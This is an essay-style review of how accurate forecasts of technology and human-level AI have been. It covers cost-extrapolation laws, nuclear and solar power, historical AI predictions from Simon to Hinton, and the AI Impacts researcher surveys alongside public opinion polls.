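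Forecasts of technology's effects were less accurate than forecasts of the technology itself, a difference Wise found to be statistically significant. In Mullins's 2018 sample, 47 of 128 forecasts about technology were right, but only 17 of 91 about the economy were, the lowest rate of any field. More than half of the economic forecasts came from scenario exercises, which were less accurate overall than trends or models, so the subject may not explain the whole difference.

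### Extrapolating costs

Long records of costs allow a better test of forecasts than old books do, because researchers can apply the same rule to every technology and check it against known results. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) did this for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy equipment. For each of many past dates, the researchers fitted each rule to the data available by then, forecast the later costs and measured the errors.

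Two rules did best. In *Wright's law*, which an aircraft engineer proposed in 1936, the cost depends on experience:

cost = *a* × (cumulative production)^(−*b*)

Each doubling of everything produced so far cuts the cost by the same percentage. In the general form of *Moore's law*, the cost depends only on time:

cost = *c* × e^(−*mt*)

Wright's law gave slightly better forecasts, but the difference was small because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows as e^(*gt*), Wright's law becomes cost = *a* × e^(−*bgt*), which is Moore's law with *m* = *bg*. For example, if each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20% and production grows by 40% a year, production doubles about every two years and the cost falls by about 10% a year. The two laws give different forecasts only when the growth rate of production changes.

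The sample is somewhat biased in favour of extrapolation, because researchers can collect long cost records only for technologies that people kept making. The database therefore contains few of the failures that Kay had in mind.

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared experts' cost forecasts for six energy technologies with forecasts from statistical models based on Wright's and Moore's laws. They checked the cost ranges that experts had given in earlier years, and the ranges they generated from the models, against actual costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did. But for almost every technology, both underestimated how far costs would fall.

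### Nuclear power and solar power

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". Kahn and Wiener were still optimistic in 1967. In a forecast from that year, included in Muehlhauser's review, installed power in the European Economic Community grows from 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. This must refer to nuclear power, because the total from all sources was already far above 3,700 megawatts. The six countries that made up the Community in 1967 had about 90,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000, a quarter of the forecast.

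Nuclear reactors worked, but they cost too much. American utilities had expected each generation to be cheaper than the last, but the cost per megawatt rose. Every plant was a huge construction project on its own site. Designs kept changing, and regulators tightened the safety rules while plants were under construction, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Delays were expensive because utilities paid interest for years before a plant produced any electricity to sell. Utilities eventually cancelled more than a hundred reactors. Even in France, where a single state company built a few standard designs, costs rose, though less steeply.

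Demand was also lower than expected. New Space Economy cites a 2002 review of American energy forecasts from 1950 to 1980, which found that forecasters had often failed to allow for surprises such as the efficiency gains after the oil embargoes of the 1970s.

With solar power, official forecasters made the opposite mistake. In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the International Energy Agency projected 244 gigawatts for 2030. The world passed that level in 2016. Capacity had grown by about 40% a year since 2000, while the agency's projection implied about 12% a year. Extending the 40% rate from 2009 would have given the right year. The agency says that its scenarios show what would happen under stated policies and are not forecasts, and governments did later add support for solar power. But the agency kept underestimating solar growth in its scenarios for years,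 and many people used them as forecasts.

Solar panel manufacturers can learn from experience faster than reactor builders. Panels are small, and factories make millions of nearly identical ones, so a manufacturer can try an improvement and apply it to the next batch within months. Reactor builders completed only a few plants a year, and what they learned from one often came too late for the next. Panel prices fell by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. Germany began guaranteeing high prices for solar electricity in 2000, which created a large market, and Chinese manufacturers expanded to supply it. Cheaper panels attracted more buyers, and the extra production lowered prices further.

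A forecaster could have noticed some of this in advance. By 2009, more than 30 years of data showed that solar panels were getting cheaper. In 1967, the nuclear industry had rapidly growing orders but no comparable record of falling costs. Growth in capacity alone would not have distinguished the two technologies, since both were growing exponentially when the forecasters made their predictions.

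### How far the patterns apply to AI

AI resembles the fields where extrapolation worked, at least in its inputs. Computation and algorithmic efficiency have improved steadily for a long time, as computers had by 1967. Cotra's and Davidson's models also assumed too little growth, much like the statistical models that Meng and colleagues tested. But Nagy and colleagues forecast costs, which anyone could look up afterwards. None of these studies tested anything like the guessed thresholds that AGI forecasts depend on.

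If AGI depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, the better comparison is with past forecasts of when breakthroughs would happen, and those were poor. Expert panels were off by an average of ten years, twice the gap between the earliest and latest of the three median dates that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave for strong AGI.

AI has something in common with both solar panels and reactors. Developers can copy a finished model at almost no cost and release an improved one every few months, so AI can improve at least as quickly as panels did. Introducing AI into a hospital or a court is more like building a reactor. Each site is different, the rules may change halfway through, and there is no long record showing that each installation costs less than the one before. This comparison supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of regulated professions. It is less relevant to software, where customers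 can often start using a new model the day it comes out.

Forecasters' weak record on social effects probably carries over to AI, as Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions suggest. This should lower confidence in forecasts that AI will transform the economy within years and in forecasts that the change will take decades, since both are predictions about social effects.

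## Predictions of human-level AI from the 1950s to the 2010s

Forecasters in the 1960s were more accurate about computers than about any other technology, but that accuracy did not extend to computers that think. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many of the original texts for Open Philanthropy, dates the peak of optimism to 1956–1973. The table lists the best-known predictions. The wording of the last two comes from The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an online catalogue that isn't always reliable.

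| Forecaster | Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1957 | "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" | 1967 | Happened in 1997 |
| Simon, 1960 | Within twenty years, machines will be able to do "any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Has not happened |
| Mathematician I. J. Good, 1965 | "more probable than not" that someone will build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century | 2000 | Did not happen by then |
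| AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, 1967 | "Within a generation", the problem of creating AI "will be substantially solved" | 1990s | Did not happen by then |
| Roboticist Hans Moravec, 1988 | "computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010" | 2010 | Did not happen by then |
| Neural-network researcher Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" | 2021 | True of some tasks, but not of the job |

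### The optimists

According to Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), Simon and Newell also predicted in the same talk that within ten years a computer would prove an important new theorem, computers would write music that critics admired, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. The last has never happened. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra, in 1996, 29 years after the deadline. If that theorem doesn't count as important, the prediction was up to 59 years late, since AI had clearly met the standard by 2026.

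Simon stood by his predictions. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) cites a 1994 interview in which he said that only the chess prediction had failed, and that it was off by a factor of four. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, forty years after Simon's talk. In emails with Rapaport (1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

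Writers often date Simon's twenty-year prediction to 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. It is less extreme in context, because Simon thought machines would be technically able to do any job but people would keep the jobs in which their relative advantage was greatest. If computers did arithmetic a thousand times faster than bookkeepers but took dictation only a hundred times faster than stenographers, firms would employ relatively fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. Simon expected people to move towards maintenance, design, management and personal service, and he thought eyes, hands and legs would be harder to replace than problem-solving. Langlois found in 2002 that this analysis had held up remarkably well. Simon was wrong about the technology but largely right about its effect on work, which is the reverse of the usual pattern in old forecasts.

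Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In 1962 he guessed that one would arrive in 1978, 16 years away, and in 1970 he guessed about 1994, 24 years away. He was better at predicting the method. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) expected such a machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry". Good (1962) thought people would be able to program computers in ordinary language if and only if machine translation became nearly perfect. Large language models brought great advances in both.

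The most quoted prediction may be fictitious. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about a robot, quotes Minsky as predicting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. It also reports that other researchers commonly said they would need 15 years. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time and later said his quotation was made up. The article misspells the robot's name, calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and claims the robot could explore the moon for months, though it could barely get down a straight corridor. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions lists the Minsky quotation without mentioning the dispute.

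Most computer scientists expected human-level AI later than these famous optimists did. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level AI within 20 years, which was roughly Minsky's timetable. Another 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years.

The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about useful tools. Companies invested in expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to one narrow task, and one saved the computer maker DEC an estimated $40 million a year. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI from the years 1971 to 1992. All three extrapolated computing power until it matched estimates of the brain's, and two were Moravec's.

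In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that the brain performs ten trillion calculations a second and expected a supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010. The fastest machines had passed it by 2002, but nobody knew how to make them intelligent. Moravec's threshold did not include the computation a machine would need to learn what a brain learns. Cotra later tried to estimate that computation in her biological anchors report.

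Hinton's prediction combined a forecast about AI with a forecast about jobs. In 2016 he advised people to stop training radiologists because AI would overtake them within five years, or possibly ten. Ten years later, deep learning has become good at reading scans. In a large Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, AI support reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44% without missing more cancers. But according to The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions, the United States has more radiologists than in 2016 and still has a shortage, which hospitals would have made worse by following Hinton's advice. Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors, talk to patients and perform procedures. Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

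### The sceptics

| Sceptic | Claim | How long it held |
|---|---|---|
| Linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, 1960 | No imaginable program could work out that "pen" means a playpen in "The box was in the pen" | More than 50 years |
| Philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, 1965 | The rule-based methods of the time would not lead to human-level intelligence | Still holds |
| US advisory committee on machine translation, 1966 | Machine translation of general scientific text was not "in immediate prospect" | Decades |
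| Mathematician James Lighthill, 1973 | The general-purpose robot was a mirage | About 50 years so far, though robots are improving |
| Cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, 1979 | Any program that could beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence | 18 years |
| Astrophysicist Piet Hut, 1997 | Computers might need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go | 19 years |

Sceptics' criticisms of existing methods held up well, but the limits they set for all future machines eventually proved wrong. Dreyfus made both kinds of claim. Muehlhauser had expected little from Dreyfus's 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, but found its criticisms largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer following hand-written rules. Many of those claims have proved false if taken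 literally, because digital computers now recognise faces and hold conversations.

Lighthill reviewed AI for the British government's science funders and argued that methods that worked on toy problems failed on real ones because the number of possibilities to search grows explosively. The government then ended its support for AI research at all but two universities, and restored funding only in the 1980s. Lighthill also expected industrial automation and the study of the brain to develop separately, and saw little future for the robotics research meant to connect them. This was a fair description for decades, until networks loosely modelled on the brain became the standard method in industry in the 2010s.

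Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, may have made the best forecast of the period. In 1961 he suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer, one whose individual components have no easily described function. This describes modern neural networks well, although they run on conventional chips. In 1963 he wrote that he did not expect spectacular results from simulated nerve cells within ten or twenty years. Muehlhauser thinks that he might have shared the optimism of the 1960s after less than 15 hours of study, but would probably have sided with Shannon after more than 40.

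Hofstadter's mistake about chess resembled one the optimists made. Many early researchers believed that a program that mastered chess would have captured the core of human intelligence, but Deep Blue could only play chess.

The two sides' errors were also similar in size. Chess took four times as long as Simon and Newell predicted, and Go took about a fifth as long as Hut predicted. Even Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, guessed in 2014 that beating the top players would take another ten years, but it took two.

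### Ray Kurzweil's predictions

Unlike most futurists, Kurzweil has published long lists of dated predictions. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019 and later years. In 2010 he graded 147 of his predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The 78% that Hines quotes counts only the entirely correct predictions. Adding the essentially correct ones gives 86%, the figure Kurzweil uses.

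Outsiders rated the book's predictions much less favourably. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses the book as one of five case studies in AI forecasting. Armstrong had divided its predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to grade them. Of their 531 verdicts, 42% were "true" or "weakly true", 43% were "false" or "weakly false", and the rest were undecided. When a larger group graded the predictions for 2019, only about a quarter of the verdicts were favourable and more than half were outright "false".

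Much of the gap for 2009 probably comes from words such as "commonly". The book predicted that people would commonly use telephones that translate speech in 2009. Apps that could do this existed by then, but few people used them. A grader could count the prediction as right because the technology existed, or wrong because it was not common. Kurzweil also had a reputation to protect, and he and Armstrong divided the text into predictions differently. A compound prediction may be graded "essentially correct" as a whole but produce both hits and misses when split up. Since Kurzweil gave no probabilities, neither set of grades can show whether he was overconfident.

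Some of the misses for 2019 were only early. Kurzweil expected people to interact with computers mostly through gestures and spoken conversation, and talking to a computer in ordinary language became common a few years later. His best-known AI prediction, that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, is not yet due. In this test, a machine tries to convince a judge in conversation that it is human. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions attributes to him a prediction that computers would "routinely pass the Turing Test" by 2019, but he says he has consistently given 2029 as the date when a computer would first pass it. In a 2025 study, judges in five-minute conversations took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil's bet on 2029 with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor has stricter rules, including two-hour interviews.

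### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

Collections of famous quotations favour extreme views, so a larger sample should be more informative. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. If someone predicted only superintelligence or a partial form of AI, he used that date unchanged. He had to judge whether phrases such as "within thirty years" described a range or a deadline.

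The predicted dates varied widely, with gaps of fifty years between experts. The most common predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away, a range that included 21 of the 62 predictions labelled "expert" and 13 of the other 33. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that researchers expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

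Armstrong and Sotala (2012) concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable both from non-expert predictions and from the 15 predictions that had already failed. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the comparison with non-experts relied on a misread spreadsheet column. Armstrong and Sotala had taken the column to identify experts, but it recorded how someone had reached a prediction, and marked predictions that relied on expert authority rather than a model or an argument. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil therefore appeared in both groups, and the journalist Darrach was classed as an expert. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the mistake only because the data were public.

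Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them:

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups clearly differ, and people who worked on AGI were the most optimistic. The table can't show which group was more accurate, because most of the predicted dates were still in the future.

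The comparison with failed predictions is weak for another reason. Only predictions whose dates had passed by 2012 could count as failures, so a 1970 prediction of AI in 2050 could not be among them. The sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 forecasts in an edited version of the sample came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, and one series of interviews from 2011–2012. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have entered the whole 1972 survey of 67 scientists as a single prediction.

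### Does past failure discredit today's forecasts?

Sceptics often argue that people who expected human-level AI soon have always been wrong, so they are probably wrong now. The simplest way to put a number on this is Laplace's rule of succession. Someone who starts with no opinion and has seen *s* successes in *n* independent trials gives the next trial a chance of

(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

By Laplace's rule of succession, after 15 failed forecasts and no successes, the next forecast has a 1 in 17 chance of being right. But the failures were not independent, since many of the forecasters knew each other and relied on the same methods. If the 15 failures count as a single trial, the chance is 1 in 3.

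A bigger problem is that whenever human-level AI first arrives, every prediction of an earlier date will have been wrong. The failed predictions therefore don't favour someone who expects it in 2100 over someone who expects it in 2030. They do show that leading researchers can be convinced and wrong, so a researcher's confidence is weak evidence without a good argument.

How far that lesson carries over depends on how much has changed. The early optimists expected programmers to write down the rules of thought. In *Will the computer outwit man*, Burck (1964) quotes two MIT researchers who had already seen that people often recognise patterns on a basis "too complex to be specified explicitly". Models that learn from examples avoid this obstacle, because nobody has to state the rule. The early forecasters also had little data to forecast from. Simon admitted in 1957 that successful programs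 were "still very few". In 1961 Minsky thought it possible, though doubtful, that an IBM 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. A 2015 smartphone was almost three million times faster than that machine.

Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress, too. Progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts, according to Planned Obsolescence. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews describes dismissing people who staked their careers on AI in the 2010s and admits that they bet correctly. If past errors discredited a whole camp, they would also discredit the people who thought useful machine translation or superhuman Go was generations away.

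The popular guess that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away was badly wrong in 1960, but in 2011 it pointed to 2026–2036, a range that includes many current forecasts. In a 2011 interview, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, which is still in the future.

Forecasters could still repeat two of the old mistakes. Like Moravec, today's modellers extrapolate a real trend to a threshold they must guess. Early researchers took chess as a sign of general intelligence, and people could now make the same mistake with mathematics, though with better grounds, because the models that prove theorems can also write software and translate, while Deep Blue could only play chess.

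## Surveys of AI researchers and the public

Famous predictions tend to come from people with unusually strong views. Surveys can measure what ordinary AI researchers expect and, when repeated, how their expectations change. AI Impacts has run the longest series, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

### How the dates have moved

For its surveys, AI Impacts invites researchers who recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022 these were two machine-learning conferences, and since 2023 they have included three more conferences and a journal. The table shows the years by which the combined answers give a 50% chance of HLMI (machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people) and of FAOL (the same for every occupation).

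| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

Grace and colleagues report the dates for the first three rounds. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio, and AI Impacts did not publish them until September 2026. The first two response rates come from *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander's June 2023 assessment of the surveys.

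The HLMI date barely moved for six years. The separate 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* also found no significant change, with its 296 respondents giving a date of 2060. The date then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The added venues don't explain the shift, because their authors gave much the same answers as authors from the original two. By December 2024 HLMI was 18 years away, compared with 45 in 2016. The FAOL date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 66 years earlier by 2024.

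The newest answers are two years old and predate most of the progress that has since surprised forecasters. Researchers would probably give an earlier date than 2042 today. Forecasters who make full use of the evidence should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so a long run of revisions towards earlier dates would suggest that researchers react too slowly. Three revisions, one of them by a single year, are too few to tell. Some researchers still think AGI will require a fundamental breakthrough, including 52.4% of respondents in the small Cybernews poll of October 2026, according to Playtech.

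In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would do so within thirty. These forecasts are closer to the normal technology view than to *AI 2027*.

### From individual answers to one curve

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts asks half of them how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asks the other half for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. It then fits a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, to each person's three points. If *F*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that respondent *i*'s curve gives to HLMI within *t* years, the combined forecast is the average:

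*F*(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)) ÷ *n*

The headline date is the year in which *F*(*t*) reaches 50%.

A curve with two parameters usually can't pass through all three points. In one example from Adamczewski (2024), *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a respondent gave an event a 90% probability of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Such errors hardly affect the combined forecast, which was almost the same when Adamczewski used curves that matched every point exactly.

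Taking the average matters much more, because the average cannot reach 80% while more than a fifth of respondents put the chance near zero. By this method, FAOL doesn't reach 80% until 2843. For 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of respondents gives FAOL a probability near 0% and another gives it one near 100%. An average of 50% can therefore come from two groups that are each nearly certain, with few people who think the chances are even.

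Adamczewski prefers to take the median probability for each year and to weight HLMI and FAOL equally in a single forecast. This gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has very little confidence that the median is better than the average, but his reanalysis shows that analysts can report a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2116 from the same survey.

Researchers also disagree widely, which a single date does not show. When AI Impacts asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, about 15% of respondents put it at 4% or less and about 15% put it at 75% or more. Researchers seem unaware of this disagreement, since only 10% said they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive.

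### Why similar questions get such different answers

In 2023 the forecast date for full automation of labor (FAOL) was 69 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), although machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Besides question order and possible confusion between feasibility and adoption, Grace and colleagues mention two other differences. Only respondents asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This is unlikely to explain much of the gap, since the respondents asked about FAOL would have to expect a disruption that delays AI for decades. Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".

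Before the FAOL question, respondents named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automatable. The most common category was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. Many researchers thus picked work close to their own, where AI has since advanced fastest.

The format of the question matters too. These were the median answers in 2023, before any curve-fitting:

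| | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 40 or 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 20 | 30% | 50% (40 years) |
| FAOL | 70 | 2% | 10% (50 years) |

AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by naming either a year or a probability, so the two groups should hold the same opinions on average. Yet those who named a year put an even chance of HLMI 20 years away, and those who named a probability put it 40 years away. Nobody knows which format gives more accurate forecasts, and AI Impacts weights them equally.

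Alexander argues that most respondents had no settled opinion and made one up on the spot. He compares them to Americans in a 2010 poll, more of whom supported the right of "gays" to serve in the military than the right of "homosexuals". Many of the survey answers are round numbers, which supports his explanation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent in 2016 gave FAOL a 10% chance of arriving within 50 years, a 50% chance within 100 and a 90% chance within 200. The same survey covered 32 narrower tasks, and the median forecast for 15 of them was exactly ten years, according to figures compiled by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. Those 15 include writing simple Python code, assembling any Lego set and beating a human in a 5-kilometre race.

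If people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, the forecast date will move later as time passes. Alexander found that this had partly happened. Between 2016 and 2022, the median date for the narrower tasks moved three years later, half as much as if it had stayed the same number of years away. The HLMI date has since broken this pattern, moving earlier by many more years than have passed.

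Grace and colleagues also used a less direct method. They asked researchers how much of the way to human-level performance their own area had come since they joined it, then extrapolated from that pace. The median result was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This makes the HLMI answers seem more plausible than the FAOL ones, but the method assumes that the remaining progress will be no harder to make than the progress so far.

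The public mostly hears about the earlier date, which is the one for HLMI. Adamczewski checked 20 publications that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the FAOL date.

When opinions are this weakly held, a change between two surveys with the same wording is better evidence than the date forecast in either one. In 2023, even the question format that produced later dates gave a forecast of 34 years until HLMI, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022. Researchers had come to expect faster progress in AI, however accurate their exact forecasts were.

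### How the near-term forecasts turned out

The surveys also ask when specific tasks will become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do them within a year if it chose to. Two people graded the 2016 forecasts in early 2023 and judged them fairly accurate.

Alexander compared the median predicted date for each of the 32 tasks with what had happened by June 2023. Six had happened earlier than expected and six were late. The respondents correctly predicted the year AI would be able to write a high-school history essay.

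Rethink Priorities checked how many tasks AI should have mastered by February 2023 according to the respondents' forecasts. The forecasts implied about nine, and the grader counted ten. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.21. It would have been 0.26 if respondents had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected it to happen 1.5 times as fast, so they judged the overall pace well.

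The experts were much worse at predicting which tasks would come first. Giving every task a 28% chance, which also implies nine expected successes, would have scored 0.22, almost the same as the experts. The comparison is slightly unfair to them, because the grader rounded their probabilities down to the nearest figure they had stated. Still, AI had progressed faster than they expected at writing and coding, and more slowly at games and robotics.

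The 2022 survey looks far worse. Alexander found that nine of the same 32 tasks had happened earlier than the median forecast, and none later. But he was writing in 2023 and the survey's earliest median date was 2024, so no task could yet have been later than forecast.

His other evidence is stronger. Respondents had given eight of those nine tasks less than a 10% chance of being achieved so soon. If all 32 tasks had a 10% chance, AI should have achieved about three. The eight were not independent, because ChatGPT alone achieved five of the nine three months after the survey closed. Respondents had expected those five to take between four and ten years. AI had achieved three others before the survey began. An AI called Pluribus beat top professionals at poker in 2019, for example, but the median respondent in 2022 expected AI to reach that level in 2027. Some respondents may have assumed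 that nobody would ask about a task AI had already mastered, and so read the question as describing a harder task.

The 2016 group may therefore have been lucky. If researchers in both years put moderately hard tasks five to ten years away, whichever group was surveyed five to ten years before a burst of progress would seem to have predicted it.

Respondents in 2023 expected that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch and to download and fine-tune a language model by itself. Agents that can do a day's software work can probably do both already. The largest errors have been in mathematics. In 2016 the median forecast for when AI would prove theorems worthy of a top journal was 2066. Even in December 2024, as Todd notes, researchers did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem until about 2054, but by October 2026 it had solved hundreds of important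 open problems.

All of these grades depend on judgement calls. Alexander judged that AI could already write a good high-school essay, but Rethink Priorities disagreed. After Alexander questioned some of the verdicts, the Rethink Priorities grader changed two of them, which worsened the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21. Alexander also grades inconsistently, counting speech transcription and generating video from a new angle as achieved for the 2016 survey but not for the 2022 one. It is also hard to judge whether a task is "feasible" if AI has not yet done it. In 2023 AI still could not beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, a task respondents had expected to be among the first achieved. The game may be hard, or no leading laboratory may have made a serious attempt.

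A new grading would be more informative, because 28 of the 32 median dates from 2016 will have passed by the end of 2026. It would still be of little use for judging the HLMI forecasts, because Rethink Priorities found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well over a few years also do so over decades. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI only a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, so if it hasn't arrived by then, that would be weak evidence about their forecast.

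### Who answers

Most researchers invited to these surveys do not respond. For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, which fell to 1,580 after it removed people it had invited by mistake. The views of the roughly 90% who did not respond are unknown.

A reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), an online summary of the 2023 results, objected that researchers who see little risk in AI might not have opened the survey. That would inflate the estimates of danger. The effect on forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive is harder to guess, because people who think it is near and people who think the excitement about AI is foolish both have a reason to reply.

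To address this problem, AI Impacts offered payment in 2023 to one random group of about a thousand researchers and none to another, and after comparing the response rates it offered everyone $50. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) found that most kinds of researcher responded at similar rates. The main exception was those with more than 1,000 citations, who were only 69% as likely to take part as the average. Seniority made little difference to how likely respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was, which suggests that the missing senior researchers did not distort that result much.

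Where researchers studied makes a larger difference to the dates they forecast. Those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. The forecast date can therefore shift between surveys because more respondents studied in China or India, even if nobody has changed their mind.

### What the public expects

Members of the public have lower expectations than experts of what AI will achieve, but they worry more about how it will affect them. The best-known comparison is a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025. Portfolio reports that 56% of AI experts, but only 17% of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. According to PC Gamer, Pew defined experts as people who worked on AI, lived in the United States and had written or presented something for an AI conference. The gap on jobs mentioned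 earlier comes from the same survey.

In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Here too, the answers depend on the question. Portfolio cites a study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers could name any concern, and only 3% named existential risk as their main one.

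Newer polls show how differently people inside and outside the industry see AI's abilities. In August 2026 Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults while Anthropic polled 1,334 of its own staff. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* gives the results:

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
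| Average share of their own work they expect AI to be able to do by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their work by then | 5% (workers) | more than half |

Anthropic's staff have a financial interest in AI's success, and they do a lot of programming, which AI does well. They also have more experience of what AI can do. Among Americans who use AI at work, 26% said that it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. The public's lower expectations may be reasonable for their own jobs but a poor guide to AI's abilities in general. The public also expected slower progress than experts did in programming. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the public's median date for AI that can reliably complete eight-hour software tasks was 2037, and the experts' was 2030.

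People can consistently expect less from AI and fear it more. A worker can lose a job to software that does only part of it, or expect the gains to go to somebody else. In both August polls, people who thought AI would take over more of their work also expected higher unemployment. But 95% of Anthropic's staff expected the company to employ more people within a year. They seem to distinguish between what AI will be able to do and whom their employer will still want to hire, the same distinction researchers are asked to make in the FAOL question.

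Morning Consult repeated its question about a Nobel-level discovery in September, and the share of adults who expected one by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. The September poll surveyed 7,613 adults, and samples of this size rarely differ by five points through chance. The rise came in the month when OpenAI published its solution to a Millennium Prize problem, but the polls cannot show whether that news caused it. Optimism about AI also varies by country and is highest in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore, so the American results are a poor guide to what the rest of the world expects.

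## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Forecasting tournaments offer prizes for accuracy, which surveys usually don't, and their organisers write questions with set dates so that they can score the answers later. In the main tournaments so far, forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. Their record on AI's wider effects is more mixed.

### Early benchmark forecasts

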